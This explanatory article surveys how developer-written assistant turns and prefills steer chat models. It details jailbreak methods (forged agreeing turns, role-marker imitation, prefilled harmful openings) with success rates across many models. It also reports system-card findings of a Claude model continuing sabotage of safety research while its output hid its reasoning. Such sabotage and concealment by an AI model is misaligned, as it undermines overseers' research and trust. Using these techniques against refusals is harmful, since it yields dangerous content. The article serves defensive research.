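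Examples help smaller models with unfamiliar conventions. Speech therapists use specialized rules to count "correct information units" in the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder. In *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026), examples raised F1 on this task from 0.385 to 0.782 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.620 to 0.817 for Llama-3.1-8B. A fixed set of examples worked as well as a set chosen for each passage. On the easier logic problems in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), eight examples raised accuracy from 71% to about 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 92% to 96% for Llama-3.1-70B. Altering all eight examples hardly changed those gains, which suggests the models learned the form of the task more than its content.

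An example is therefore probably worth including for the shop's slipping chain, because the label depends on a house rule. A stronger model might do just as well if the developer stated the rule instead. The newest large models in these studies are GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, so developers using current models have to run their own tests or rely on the providers' advice.

### What providers advise, and what a label changes

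That advice is inconsistent, even within one company. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including examples and says that clear ones can replace the instructions. Google's *Include few-shot examples* tells developers to always accompany examples with clear instructions. Google also warns that too many examples can make the model imitate them too closely.

Anthropic has become more cautious about examples. In 2025 it was still telling developers "More examples = better performance". Its *Prompting best practices* still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, but asks for only a few good ones. Its *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* adds that examples aren't always necessary and that newer models pay very close attention to their details. For tool use, Anthropic now advises against them. *The new rules of context engineering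 for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that examples narrow the range of approaches Anthropic's newest models explore, and suggests designing tools with self-explanatory options, such as a to-do list with a fixed set of statuses. In early 2025 OpenAI gave similar advice for its reasoning models, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, telling developers to try without examples first and add them only afterwards.

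OpenAI and Anthropic recommend quoting examples inside another message. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* puts them in a developer message, with numbered tags that pair each product review with its label. OpenAI's *Prompting* puts them in user messages, which would give them less authority. Anthropic wraps them in example tags so Claude can distinguish them from instructions.

When OpenAI first documented its chat format, it recommended writing each line of a sample dialogue as a separate system message, with a name field that identified the speaker as an example user or an example assistant. This approach falls between quoting examples and writing real turns. OpenAI illustrated it with a translation from English to French.

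Labels of this kind keep much of what makes few-shot dialogue useful. Each question is still followed by its own answer, and the examples still show how long an answer should be. The label also reduces the risk that the bot will look up order 2209, and it lets anyone reading the logs separate the examples from the real conversation. But the examples lose the assistant marker, so the sample answers no longer appear in the exact position where the model's own answer will go. The results for small models suggest that this position can matter a lot. The examples also become system text, so an accidental detail in one of them could look like an instruction.

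A developer can get most of both benefits by writing the examples as real turns and stating in the system prompt that the first two exchanges are examples. Like OpenAI's name field, this statement depends on the developer's honesty. A developer who wants the model to believe an invented conversation happened will leave the statement out.

### Which uses need an assistant turn

The uses divide fairly well according to whether the end user saw the words as part of the conversation.

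| Use | Did the end user see it? | Where else it could go | Need for an assistant turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed greeting | Yes | The system prompt can quote it | Low |
| History from another provider | Yes | A single user message, with some loss of accuracy | High |
| Human takeover | Yes | A developer message can report what the colleague wrote and decided | Moderate |
| Corrected or redacted reply | Yes, in its corrected form | A developer message can note a correction, but the original stays in the transcript | High |
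| Summary of old turns | No | The provider's own compaction, or a labeled summary in another message | Low |
| Few-shot dialogue | No | Tagged examples in the system prompt | Low for strong models, higher for small ones |

The case for letting developers write assistant turns is strongest for redaction. A developer could tell the model in a developer message that the customer never saw the address, but the address would still be in the transcript, where the model could repeat it. Deleting the whole turn would also remove everything else the bot told the customer. A provider could allow redaction without allowing every other kind of edit, for example by letting developers delete text from a turn but not add any. That rule wouldn't help with imported history, where the whole turn is new to the provider.

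Few-shot prompting is a weaker reason to let developers write assistant turns for large commercial models, which often need no examples and can usually use ones placed in the system prompt. Writing examples as actual assistant turns helps most clearly with small open-weight models, where no provider can block the practice.

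## How forged assistant turns weaken refusals

A model is more likely to answer a harmful request if the transcript shows that it has already agreed to. If somebody asks the bicycle shop's bot how to get through the lock on a bike that may not be theirs, the bot will probably refuse. But suppose the transcript contains a forged assistant turn in which the bot offers to explain how, and the latest user message only accepts the offer. To refuse, the bot would have to go back on something it appears to have said, and many models comply instead.

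A jailbreak is any method of getting a model past its safety training. Many jailbreaks require careful wording or a computer search for text that confuses the model, but a forged assistant turn requires only an API that accepts it. The forged turn differs only in content from the turns developers insert as greetings and sample answers.

### Microsoft's Context Compliance Attack

In March 2025, Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem of Microsoft published a test of this method, which they call the Context Compliance Attack. They tried it on 18 models with 11 tasks, ranging from a recipe for the poison ricin to a profanity-filled rant about inflation. Microsoft's blog post announcing the work also gives the number as 11, but its tables omit one task, a scene depicting date rape. The researchers ran the attack five times per task, checked the outputs by hand, and counted a task as a success if any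 attempt produced the forbidden content.

| Model | Successful tasks out of 11 | Tasks that failed every time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B and 70B) | 0 | All |
| o1 | 6 | Methamphetamine, ricin, date rape scene, ransomware, pipe bomb |
| Phi-4 | 6 or 7 | Methamphetamine, white nationalist manifesto, date rape scene, explicit sex |
| o3-mini | 8 | Methamphetamine, phone scam, pipe bomb |
| GPT-4.5 | 9 | White nationalist manifesto, pipe bomb |
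| GPT-4o | 9 | Pipe bomb, explicit sex |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 (32B and 72B) | 10 | Explicit sex |
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Gemini 2 Flash, Yi 1.5 34B | 11 | None |

Phi-4's total is uncertain because Microsoft puts one of its successes, a violent story, in brackets without explaining why.

The scoring rule favors the attack. If a model gave in 20% of the time and the attempts were independent, it would have a 67% chance of giving in at least once in five attempts. A model that usually refuses could therefore look as vulnerable as one that never does. The rule probably changed few of these results, though, because Microsoft reports that most tasks succeeded on the first attempt. The explicit sex scene was the hardest to obtain, taking up to five attempts on some models. The failures are not conclusive either, because a model that gives in a third of the time would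 still refuse all five attempts about 13% of the time.

A bigger problem is that Microsoft doesn't report how the same models responded when asked directly, without forged turns. Many models will write a fight scene or a foul-mouthed rant on request, so those successes show little about forged turns. The ricin recipe is more informative, because providers train their models to refuse such requests. Microsoft also observed that a model that had complied on one topic often became more willing to discuss related ones, but it gives no figures.

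*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) made the comparison that Microsoft left out. It tested each model with a direct harmful request, with a longer text that led up to the request, and with the same content laid out as a dialogue in which the assistant's turns agree with the user's premise. The dialogue succeeded most often on every model, followed by the longer text and then the direct request. Part of the effect therefore comes from the content and part from the dialogue format. The comparison may favor dialogue somewhat, because the method searches for effective prompts by evolving simulated conversations.

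### Consistency, or a gap in safety training

One explanation is that models tend to stay consistent with what came before, and that chat training reinforces this tendency by rewarding replies that follow the thread of a conversation. After an assistant turn that offers help, providing the help is the natural continuation. The results of *ContextualJailbreak* fit this explanation, as do the earlier results on few-shot dialogue, in which small models answered more accurately when the examples were chat turns instead of plain text.

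Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, attribute the effect of forged assistant turns to safety training. During that training, harmful requests come from the user, and the model is rewarded for refusing them. The assistant turns in the training data are mostly answers that the developers approved. Duan and Qian argue that the model therefore learns to scrutinize what users say but never learns to doubt statements that appear to be its own. They compare it to a program that checks a password at login and then trusts everything in the session.

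Their experiment adds little support for this hypothesis. They attacked one Google model, a preview version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that generates images, by putting the harmful instructions in a forged model turn and following it with an innocuous user message. They claim in the abstract that this succeeds much more often than attacks through the user's message. But the September 2025 version of the paper, whose conclusion is just the words "Work in progress", contains only a few sample images and no success rates.

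Neither experiment can separate the two explanations, because turning a single text into a dialogue both makes it look more like a conversation and moves some of the words under the assistant marker, the change that Duan and Qian think matters. Llama 2 resisted all 11 of Microsoft's tasks and Llama 3.1 resisted none. Training evidently makes a difference, since every competent chat model should give in if only consistency mattered, although Llama 2 may have refused more requests of every kind.

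*Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models assign a higher probability to a harmful answer when it comes later in a conversation than when it immediately follows the request. This also suggests that safety training has gaps, since it is what one would expect if training mostly taught models to refuse immediately after a request.

The two explanations are compatible. A model's tendency to stay consistent can lead it toward the harmful answer, and its safety training may never have taught it to resist in that situation. If so, providers could reduce the problem by training models on forged transcripts and rewarding them for departing from the forged turns. This training would have to avoid making the bicycle shop's bot disown every answer that the shop had corrected or redacted.

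### Forging a turn without access to the assistant role

Meng and colleagues also measured success rates on a larger scale than Microsoft. They tested eight open models and two OpenAI models on three standard collections of harmful requests, the largest with 520. One version of their attack makes it look as though the model has already started a harmful answer and asks it to continue, which adapts prefill attacks to the conversation history. The other disguises the request as a harmless exercise and postpones the answer. The table gives the success rate from a single attempt on the largest collection, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 2.

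| Model | Answer apparently started | Disguised and postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |

No single version works on every model. Gemma 2 rarely resisted the version that Llama 3.1 8B always resisted, but it resisted the other much more often. Meng and colleagues attribute such differences to the kinds of attack each developer covered in safety training. In most model families, the larger models were more vulnerable, perhaps because they are better at following what the conversation seems to require.

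The paper's headline figures are higher, at 89% for Llama 3.1 8B and 82% for GPT-4o, because the paper allows ten attempts and rewords the request after each failure. Microsoft's rule is similarly generous. Using Llama Guard 3 as the judge, which is stricter about what counts as safe, also raises the single-attempt rate for GPT-4o from 53% to 74%.

These rates don't isolate the effect of forged turns, because the attack also replaces the system prompt. When Meng and colleagues ran the first version without replacing the system prompt, its success rate fell from 57% to 1% on Llama 3 8B, but only from 91% to 87% on Gemma 2 9B. Developers normally write the system prompt, so a ban on forged assistant turns would still let them replace it. An older attack that uses a single user message succeeded nearly as often on GPT-4o (48%), though it often changed the meaning of the request.

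Meng and colleagues also argue that an attacker doesn't need access to the assistant role. Someone who imitates the chat template's role markers in an ordinary chat box may be able to make part of their message look like a separate assistant turn. The attacker would need to know the template, but many products are built on open models with published templates, and Meng and colleagues describe a way to work out which one a product uses.

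Their success rates probably don't show how well this works, because they ran their tests through APIs, where an attacker can write assistant turns directly. A provider can also strip its own markers out of user messages, but that wouldn't solve the whole problem. Ye and colleagues found that forged reasoning in a model's own style can succeed even inside a user's message.

A provider that banned developer-written assistant turns would therefore still have to deal with imitations in user messages. A ban would probably weaken this kind of attack without ending it, since in *ContextualJailbreak* a single text still worked better than a direct request.

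### From hundreds of invented answers to one

Many-shot jailbreaking, an older attack that Anil and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, also relies on invented answers. They filled a prompt with up to 256 made-up exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added the question they wanted answered. A few exchanges had little effect, but the attack became steadily more effective as they added more, following the same kind of curve as ordinary learning from examples. It worked on the leading models of the time, including Claude 2.0 and GPT-4.

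Anil and colleagues found that training a model to refuse such prompts only increased the number of exchanges the attack needed. Checking and modifying the prompt before the model read it worked much better, in one case reducing the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

Microsoft contrasts its own attack with those that require carefully engineered prompts, such as many-shot jailbreaking. A year after Anil and colleagues published their work, one forged turn was enough to get harmful answers from most of the models Microsoft tested. Microsoft didn't try hundreds of examples, so its results don't show whether newer models are also weak against them. Anthropic's more recent tests measure how models respond to harmful inserted turns in general and don't score many-shot prompts separately.

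### Anthropic's scores for its own models

The models tested by Microsoft and by Meng and colleagues are now out of date. Anthropic publishes more recent measurements in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) explains the method. One AI model, the investigator, tries to provoke bad behavior in simulated scenarios. It can play the user, invent tool results and write assistant turns for the model under test. Another model then scores the transcripts on many measures, including "full-turn prefill susceptibility", which covers concerning behavior after the investigator has inserted harmful turns in the tested model's voice.

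Over about 2,400 investigations, Opus 4.6 did slightly better on this measure than Opus 4.5. Anthropic had told the investigator to insert complete turns more often and use prefills less often than in earlier audits. Anthropic considers prefills more powerful, but outside developers can't use them with Opus 4.6.

The scores are hard to interpret on their own because they are averages. A model that occasionally does something terrible can get the same score as one that often does something minor. Anthropic compares a model that gives detailed guidance on chemical weapons a quarter of the time with one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. The number of investigations also overstates the evidence because, according to Anthropic's more recent cards, the judge scores this measure only if the investigator used a forged assistant turn.

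Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, reported improvements on essentially all its safety measures. Outside testers found an exception when they gave the model transcripts in which it appeared to have already started undermining AI safety research in small ways. An early version actively continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its visible output didn't match its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6, which suggests that it was hiding what it was doing.

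Anthropic called this result disappointing but considered it a narrow weakness, because the model had become better at resisting inserted text that sought help with things like weapons. The testers pointed out that a model would have to start undermining research on its own for this situation to arise in real use. The result still helps decide between the explanations. The model didn't need to grant a new harmful request from a user, only to continue misconduct already in the transcript, and the consistency explanation predicts that it would.

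The improvement didn't last. In June, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards for trusted partners. According to their *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to harmful inserted turns as Sonnet 4.6, and more susceptible than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8. In tests by both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, it also more readily continued misconduct that it had supposedly started on its own initiative. Anthropic didn't consider this actively dangerous. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6.

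Some of these regressions may be side effects of other improvements. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the Mythos 5 assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview's review lists susceptibility to inserted text among the regressions. It adds that staff had expected some regressions because of decisions to improve the model in other ways, but doesn't specify which ones.

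By September, the score had improved again. In about 4,100 investigations for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Opus 5 but less susceptible than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Some of these investigations also inserted text into the model's private reasoning, which paying customers can't do, so the score may overstate what a developer could achieve.

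Susceptibility therefore hasn't fallen steadily across Claude models, even though most of Anthropic's other safety measures improved between several of these releases. Anthropic revises its scenarios and changes the investigator and judge between cards, so only comparisons within a single card are reliable, and the size of the overall change is unclear.

The cards also don't show how Claude compares with current models from OpenAI and Google on inserted turns. The Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview cards compare Claude with other companies' models using a smaller, public version of the audit, and those comparisons don't include a score for inserted turns.

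### How much filters catch

A provider can back up the model's refusals with the input and output filters that Microsoft recommends, which are classifiers separate from the model. These filters seem well suited to the problem, because a forged turn may make the model more likely to write a ricin recipe, but the recipe still has to appear in the reply, where the output filter can check for it.

Filters that read only the input do less well. Meng and colleagues tested several defenses on Gemma 2 9B, using attacks that had already succeeded without them. OpenAI's free moderation tool let through every prompt from the version in which the model seems to have started answering, and 73% of those from the disguised version. A second language model that inspected the input did better but still let through about two-thirds of the prompts from each version. They explain that the last message hides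 the attack's purpose because it only asks the assistant to refine its earlier answer. A filter that weighted the whole history equally should have a better chance of catching these attacks.

They didn't test output filters, arguing that a filter would have to wait for the complete reply, whereas chat services show replies as the model writes them. That objection matters less for applications that don't show text while the model is writing, such as the bicycle shop's ticket classifier.

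Anthropic runs classifiers on its newest models. Depending on the subject and the product, they can end the conversation or hand it to a less capable model. For the September card, Anthropic repeated its audit on about 720 conversation-only scenarios with these protections switched on. It found that misuse scores were so low that they mostly reflected a willingness to give slight help. Handing a conversation to another model made some scores slightly worse because the replacement was less well aligned, although its knowledge of dangerous subjects was also more limited. Anthropic discusses these results in terms of misuse in general and doesn't single out inserted turns.

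Anthropic says that its cybersecurity classifiers still block some harmless requests, though fewer than when it launched Fable 5. The classifiers it added for Fable 5 also concentrate on a few subjects, namely cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work on building advanced AI models. If someone uses a forged turn to get help with a phone scam or a hateful manifesto instead, much more depends on whether the model itself refuses.

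## Prefill: how starting the model's reply steers it

A prefill supplies the opening of the model's next reply. Anthropic considers it more powerful than an inserted turn because of how language models produce text.

### What happens when the first words are fixed

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Call the transcript x and the tokens of the reply y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. The probability of the whole reply is a product, in which each token's probability depends on the transcript and on every token before it:

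P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A prefill fixes the first k tokens of the reply, and the model picks token k + 1 as if it had written them itself. How likely the model was to choose those tokens no longer matters, so an opening it would have written once in a thousand replies works as well as a common one. Prefilling is stronger than asking the model to begin with certain words, because a model that is asked still has to write the words and can decline.

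Suppose the bicycle shop's bot gets the request about the bike lock again, this time without any forged turns. The probabilities here are invented. If the model hasn't yet started a refusal, it has a 95% chance of starting one at the first token, 60% at the second and 40% at the third. At each of the next 47 tokens, the chance is only 0.2%. Once a refusal starts, it continues to the end of the reply.

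Without a prefill, the chance of a complete harmful answer is 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.998⁴⁷, or about 1%. The chance rises quickly if someone other than the model writes the first tokens.

| Tokens prefilled | Chance of a complete harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 91% |

All four rows describe the same model. The prefill skips the three places where nearly all the refusals would have started, without changing the model's later probabilities.

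### Ordinary uses

Developers use the same effect to control the format of harmless replies. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, gives the example of JSON, a data format that encloses its contents in curly brackets. The shop's ticket classifier might have to return a JSON object to a program that would fail if the reply began with a friendly sentence. If the developer prefills the opening bracket, the model is very unlikely to write that sentence next.

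A prefill can also skip a preamble. When the shop translates its repair guides, it can start the reply with "Here is the translation:" so that the model goes straight to the translation. If the shop runs a cycling quiz hosted by a grumpy old mechanic called Gus, starting every reply with his name and a grumble helps the model stay in character through a long game.

Sometimes a reply reaches the length limit and stops mid-sentence. The developer can send the unfinished text back as a prefill, and the model continues from where it stopped. In this case the model, not the developer, wrote the prefilled text.

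A prefill controls only the start of a reply. The model can still omit the closing bracket of a JSON object or add a comment after it. It can also become less accurate if the prefill replaces its reasoning. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports the effect of adding prefills to a set of mathematics problems. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b normally got 96% right, but almost every type of prefill that bypassed its reasoning and began the answer lowered its score by 10 to 54 percentage points. The prefills left the reasoning of two Qwen3-Next models intact, and their scores mostly fell little or not at all.

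### Why safety training settles on the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found a pattern in real models similar to the one in the invented example. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. Qi and colleagues put refusal phrases at the start of replies by the base version, which had no safety training. The base model gave harmful answers to 69% of requests when it wrote its own opening, but to between 2% and 16% when it had to continue a refusal. It had already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to begin its replies with a refusal.

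Qi and colleagues then compared the predictions of safety-trained and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than over later ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat completed a harmful answer in 42% of cases when the researchers prefilled the first five tokens, and in 57% when they prefilled 40.

They blame the way developers collect training data. People who write sample replies don't naturally write half of a dangerous answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, which scores replies the model generates itself, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the half-finished dangerous answer that would be penalized.

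Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, also offer a mathematical reason. In the simplest kind of training, the loss for a token the model should have predicted is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Training pushes the token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.98 for a token given a 2% chance and 0.01 for one given a 99% chance. Once a refusal has started, even a model without safety training gives the following words a high probability, so training changes little there.

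Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the later tokens are nearly certain. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but reached only about 0.5. They call this a soft version of the assumption, which is reasonable, but it means the proof describes a tendency in real models without establishing how strong it is.

The argument connects the two explanations for why forged turns work, a preference for consistency and a gap in safety training. If Lyu and colleagues are right, the preference for consistency helps produce the gap, because training does not change whatever the model would have continued anyway.

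It also predicts that replies are vulnerable past the opening. Lyu and colleagues began replies with a genuine refusal, switched to a short harmful passage partway through, and let the model continue. More than 75% of these attempts succeeded on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B. This is still a prefill, since the attacker writes everything before the model takes over, but a model that had learned to protect only its first words would have no defense against it.

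### Training models to change course

In the invented example, if further training raised the chance of a refusal at each of the later 47 tokens from 0.2% to 5%, the chance of a complete harmful answer would fall from 91% to 9% with three tokens prefilled, and from 1% to 0.1% without a prefill. A tester could easily miss the second change. Ordinary refusal tests therefore reveal very little about how a model responds to prefills.

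Qi and colleagues tried this with what they call safety recovery examples, which are training replies that begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then break off into a refusal, sometimes mid-sentence. After further training on 256 harmful requests, with the harmful beginning present half the time, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed 3% to 5% of prefilled answers, compared with 42% to 57% before. To preserve the model's usual behavior, they mixed in ordinary requests with its original answers. On a general helpfulness test, a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's 51.8% of the time before this training and 49.5% after.

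Later work supports the method but shows that its protection depends on what the training examples cover. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), models trained without harmful openings tended to become more vulnerable as the prefill got longer. Lyu and colleagues compared three kinds of further training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using attacks with 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text. The ranges run from the shortest harmful text to the longest.

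| Further training on | Success when harmful text opens the reply | Success when it follows the start of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75% to 84% | 77% to 86% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 4% to 21% | 18% to 34% |
| Refusals after harmful text at any point | 7% to 21% | 3% to 6% |

Training on more ordinary refusals hardly helps. Training against harmful openings helps a great deal against those openings and somewhat less against later switches. Training on switches throughout the reply protects against both, but a model trained this way still completed about a fifth of the answers when the prefill supplied 100 tokens, compared with only 50 in its training examples.

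Reasoning models need this kind of training for their thinking as well as their answers. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started other models' thinking with 200 words of reasoning from a weaker, less safe model. One model with 8 billion parameters gave safe answers to 58% of 313 harmful requests when it reasoned for itself, and to 45% when it had to continue the weaker model's reasoning.

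Peng and colleagues' remedy, RECAP, plants a bad start to some of the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning and rewards only the final answer. The planted reasoning leans toward helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the model has to abandon it to earn a high reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests raised the share of safe answers under the attack from 45% to 79%, and RECAP raised it to 99%. The RECAP-trained model still gave safe answers to 97% of requests after three rounds in which the researchers told it to start again and planted bad reasoning each time.

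Safety training often makes models less helpful on harmless requests that sound dangerous, but RECAP avoided this. The original model answered such requests helpfully 90% of the time, compared with 78% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 92% after RECAP. RECAP also preserved scores in mathematics, and the model's replies were about as long as those from ordinary training. Safety was worse when every harmful request in training came with planted reasoning than when only some did, because the model had no practice at starting its own reasoning well.

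Some methods improve resistance to prefills without targeting them as directly. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a method designed for attacks in the user's message cut the average success rate of prefills on five models from 50% to 22%, though prefills still succeeded on Llama3-8B 84% to 88% of the time. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged training with a standard method that teaches models to prefer good answers to bad ones. Staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually worn off. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) found that, for most base models, its method resisted prefills better than ordinary fine-tuning. The resulting models also refused fewer safe requests.

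A model may also keep writing a harmful reply even when its internal activity indicates that the reply is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant turn into the middle of a reply and examined the model's internal activity there. Harmful and harmless replies were much easier to tell apart at those markers than at ordinary words, and the difference grew as the harmful text got longer. A provider could in principle use these markers to check a reply at intervals while the model is still writing it.

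*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A provider would want refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, doesn't reduce general ability, and responds to small corrections. None of the methods achieved all three.

Most of the measured gains come from small open models; the largest in Peng's main experiments had 14 billion parameters. These results show that developers can train models to recover at a modest cost, but not how much of this training commercial providers already do.

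### How often prefills obtain harmful answers

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test of prefill attacks on open-weight models. They tried 23 strategies on 50 models from six providers, with five differently worded prefills for each strategy and request. Their main set of 179 requests focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as successful only if two separate safety classifiers both rated the answer seriously harmful.

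On five of the six large, recent models examined most closely, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests. If an attacker could try all 23 strategies, success approached 100%. The sixth model, Qwen3-Next Thinking, was more resistant, with success rates of about 32% for the best strategy and 75% for trying all 23.

Some of these models weren't very safe even without a prefill. Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without one, to match the number of attempts in the attack, and DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests. Prefilling raises that rate less for DeepSeek-R1 than for Kimi-K2-Thinking or Qwen3-Next, which refused the most in the same test.

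How often a prefill succeeds depends heavily on its wording. Averaged over the six models, a general statement of willingness succeeded on 20% of requests, while one that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47%. The three most effective strategies averaged between 67% and 74%. Larger models were mostly about as vulnerable as smaller ones in the same family.

Reasoning models were harder to score because, when the prefill went at the start of their thinking, most wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these as successes because the reasoning contained organized, detailed instructions. That is fair for an open-weight model, since whoever runs it can read everything it writes. Harmful reasoning would matter less on an API that encrypts the reasoning and lets only the model write it.

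Prefills in the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b succeeded on only 25% of requests, even with every strategy available. Prefills that bypassed the reasoning stage succeeded on at least 99%. A prefill tailored to imitate the model's own safety checks succeeded on 92% without bypassing the reasoning, and it lowered the model's mathematics score by only about 5 points. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill raised the success rate from 32% to 55%, and cutting the reasoning short afterward raised it to 84%.

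Better resistance to prefills would still leave people who run open-weight models with other ways to get harmful answers. For example, they can edit a model's parameters to remove its tendency to refuse. Edited versions of three of these models answered 78% to 98% of the same requests. Struppek and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare the quality of the harmful answers from the two methods. It rated the prefilled model's answers better in 87% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but rated the edited model's answers better in 86% and 92% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next models.

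An attacker doesn't need much effort or expertise. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) tried three simple prefills on 100 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any of the three worked. The success rate was 22% on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. Without an attack, all three models refused more than 93% of the requests, and Qwen3-8B refused the most. On that model, keeping the same words but slightly changing the formatting raised the success rate from 61% to 98%.

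Gemma-7B often continued the prefill briefly and then refused, sometimes mid-thought. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis can't fully explain why it did this more than the other models, but this is the behavior that recovery training is meant to teach. They also used a computer search to find text that would work on many requests. This raised success on Gemma to 31%, but it required far more computing and did worse than the simple prefills on the other two models.

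Closed models can be just as vulnerable when their APIs accept prefills. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis cite a 2025 experiment that repeatedly revised each prefill to make it more effective, without access to the models' inner workings. Its success rates exceeded 99% on several leading models, some of them closed.

Trend Micro's figures are much lower. The company used its scanning tool to make 420 attempts on each model, trying 14 variants of the attack to obtain either malicious code or the system prompt. The write-up refers to 11 models but gives results for ten, seven of which accepted the prefill.

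| Model | Where it ran | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google's cloud | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Google's cloud | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-hosted | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Self-hosted | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft's cloud | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-instruct | Self-hosted | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Microsoft's cloud | 0.5% |

Most of the successes came from variants that also included made-up earlier turns in which the model accepted an unrestricted persona, so these rates measure the combined effect of inserted turns and prefills. A success here can also be far milder than one in a test about chemical weapons. One of the published successes is a one-line script that makes a browser display a message, a standard classroom illustration of a security flaw.

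### Why the rates are so far apart

Differences in scoring account for part of the gap between 0.5% and 99%. Trend Micro divided successful attempts by all attempts. The other two studies measured whether an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed.

| Study | Models | Attempts per request | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | 50 open-weight models | Up to 115 | Requests on which any attempt worked |
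| Dotsinski and Eustratiadis | Three small open-weight models | 3 | Requests on which any attempt worked |
| Do | Seven models that accepted the prefill, some open and some closed | Several variants | Individual attempts that worked |

If each of Trend Micro's 14 variants had an independent 15.7% chance of succeeding against Gemini 2.5 Flash, at least one would succeed on 91% of requests. The same calculation gives 6% for GPT-4o mini. The real figures would probably be lower, because if one variant fails on a request, the others are more likely to fail on it too. But a low success rate per attempt doesn't mean an attacker will usually fail.

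Scoring can't explain all of the difference in results. A single simple prefill succeeded on about 60% or more of the requests that Dotsinski and Eustratiadis put to Qwen3-8B, while Trend Micro recorded 3.3% per attempt on Qwen3-32B. Model size is unlikely to be the main reason, given what Struppek and colleagues found about it. A commercial provider's filters are also unlikely to be the reason, because Trend Micro's Qwen3-32B was self-hosted. The two tests used different judges and different requests, and asking for a hidden system prompt tests something different from asking for help with a crime.

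The software in front of the model may also matter. An API can accept an assistant message in the last position without treating it as unfinished. If the chat template adds an end marker, the attempted prefill becomes an inserted turn, and the model begins a fresh turn in which it can refuse as usual. Do notes that the models on Microsoft's cloud accepted the prefill but sometimes backtracked. An added end marker could explain this, but so could good recovery training.

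Training matters, since Gemma-7B and Qwen3-8B scored 22% and 99% with the same prefills and scoring method. Filters should also help on hosted services, but anyone running an open-weight model can switch them off. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis expect filters to offer only limited protection, which seems too pessimistic for filters that check the finished answer. None of these tests compares the same hosted model with and without its filters, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

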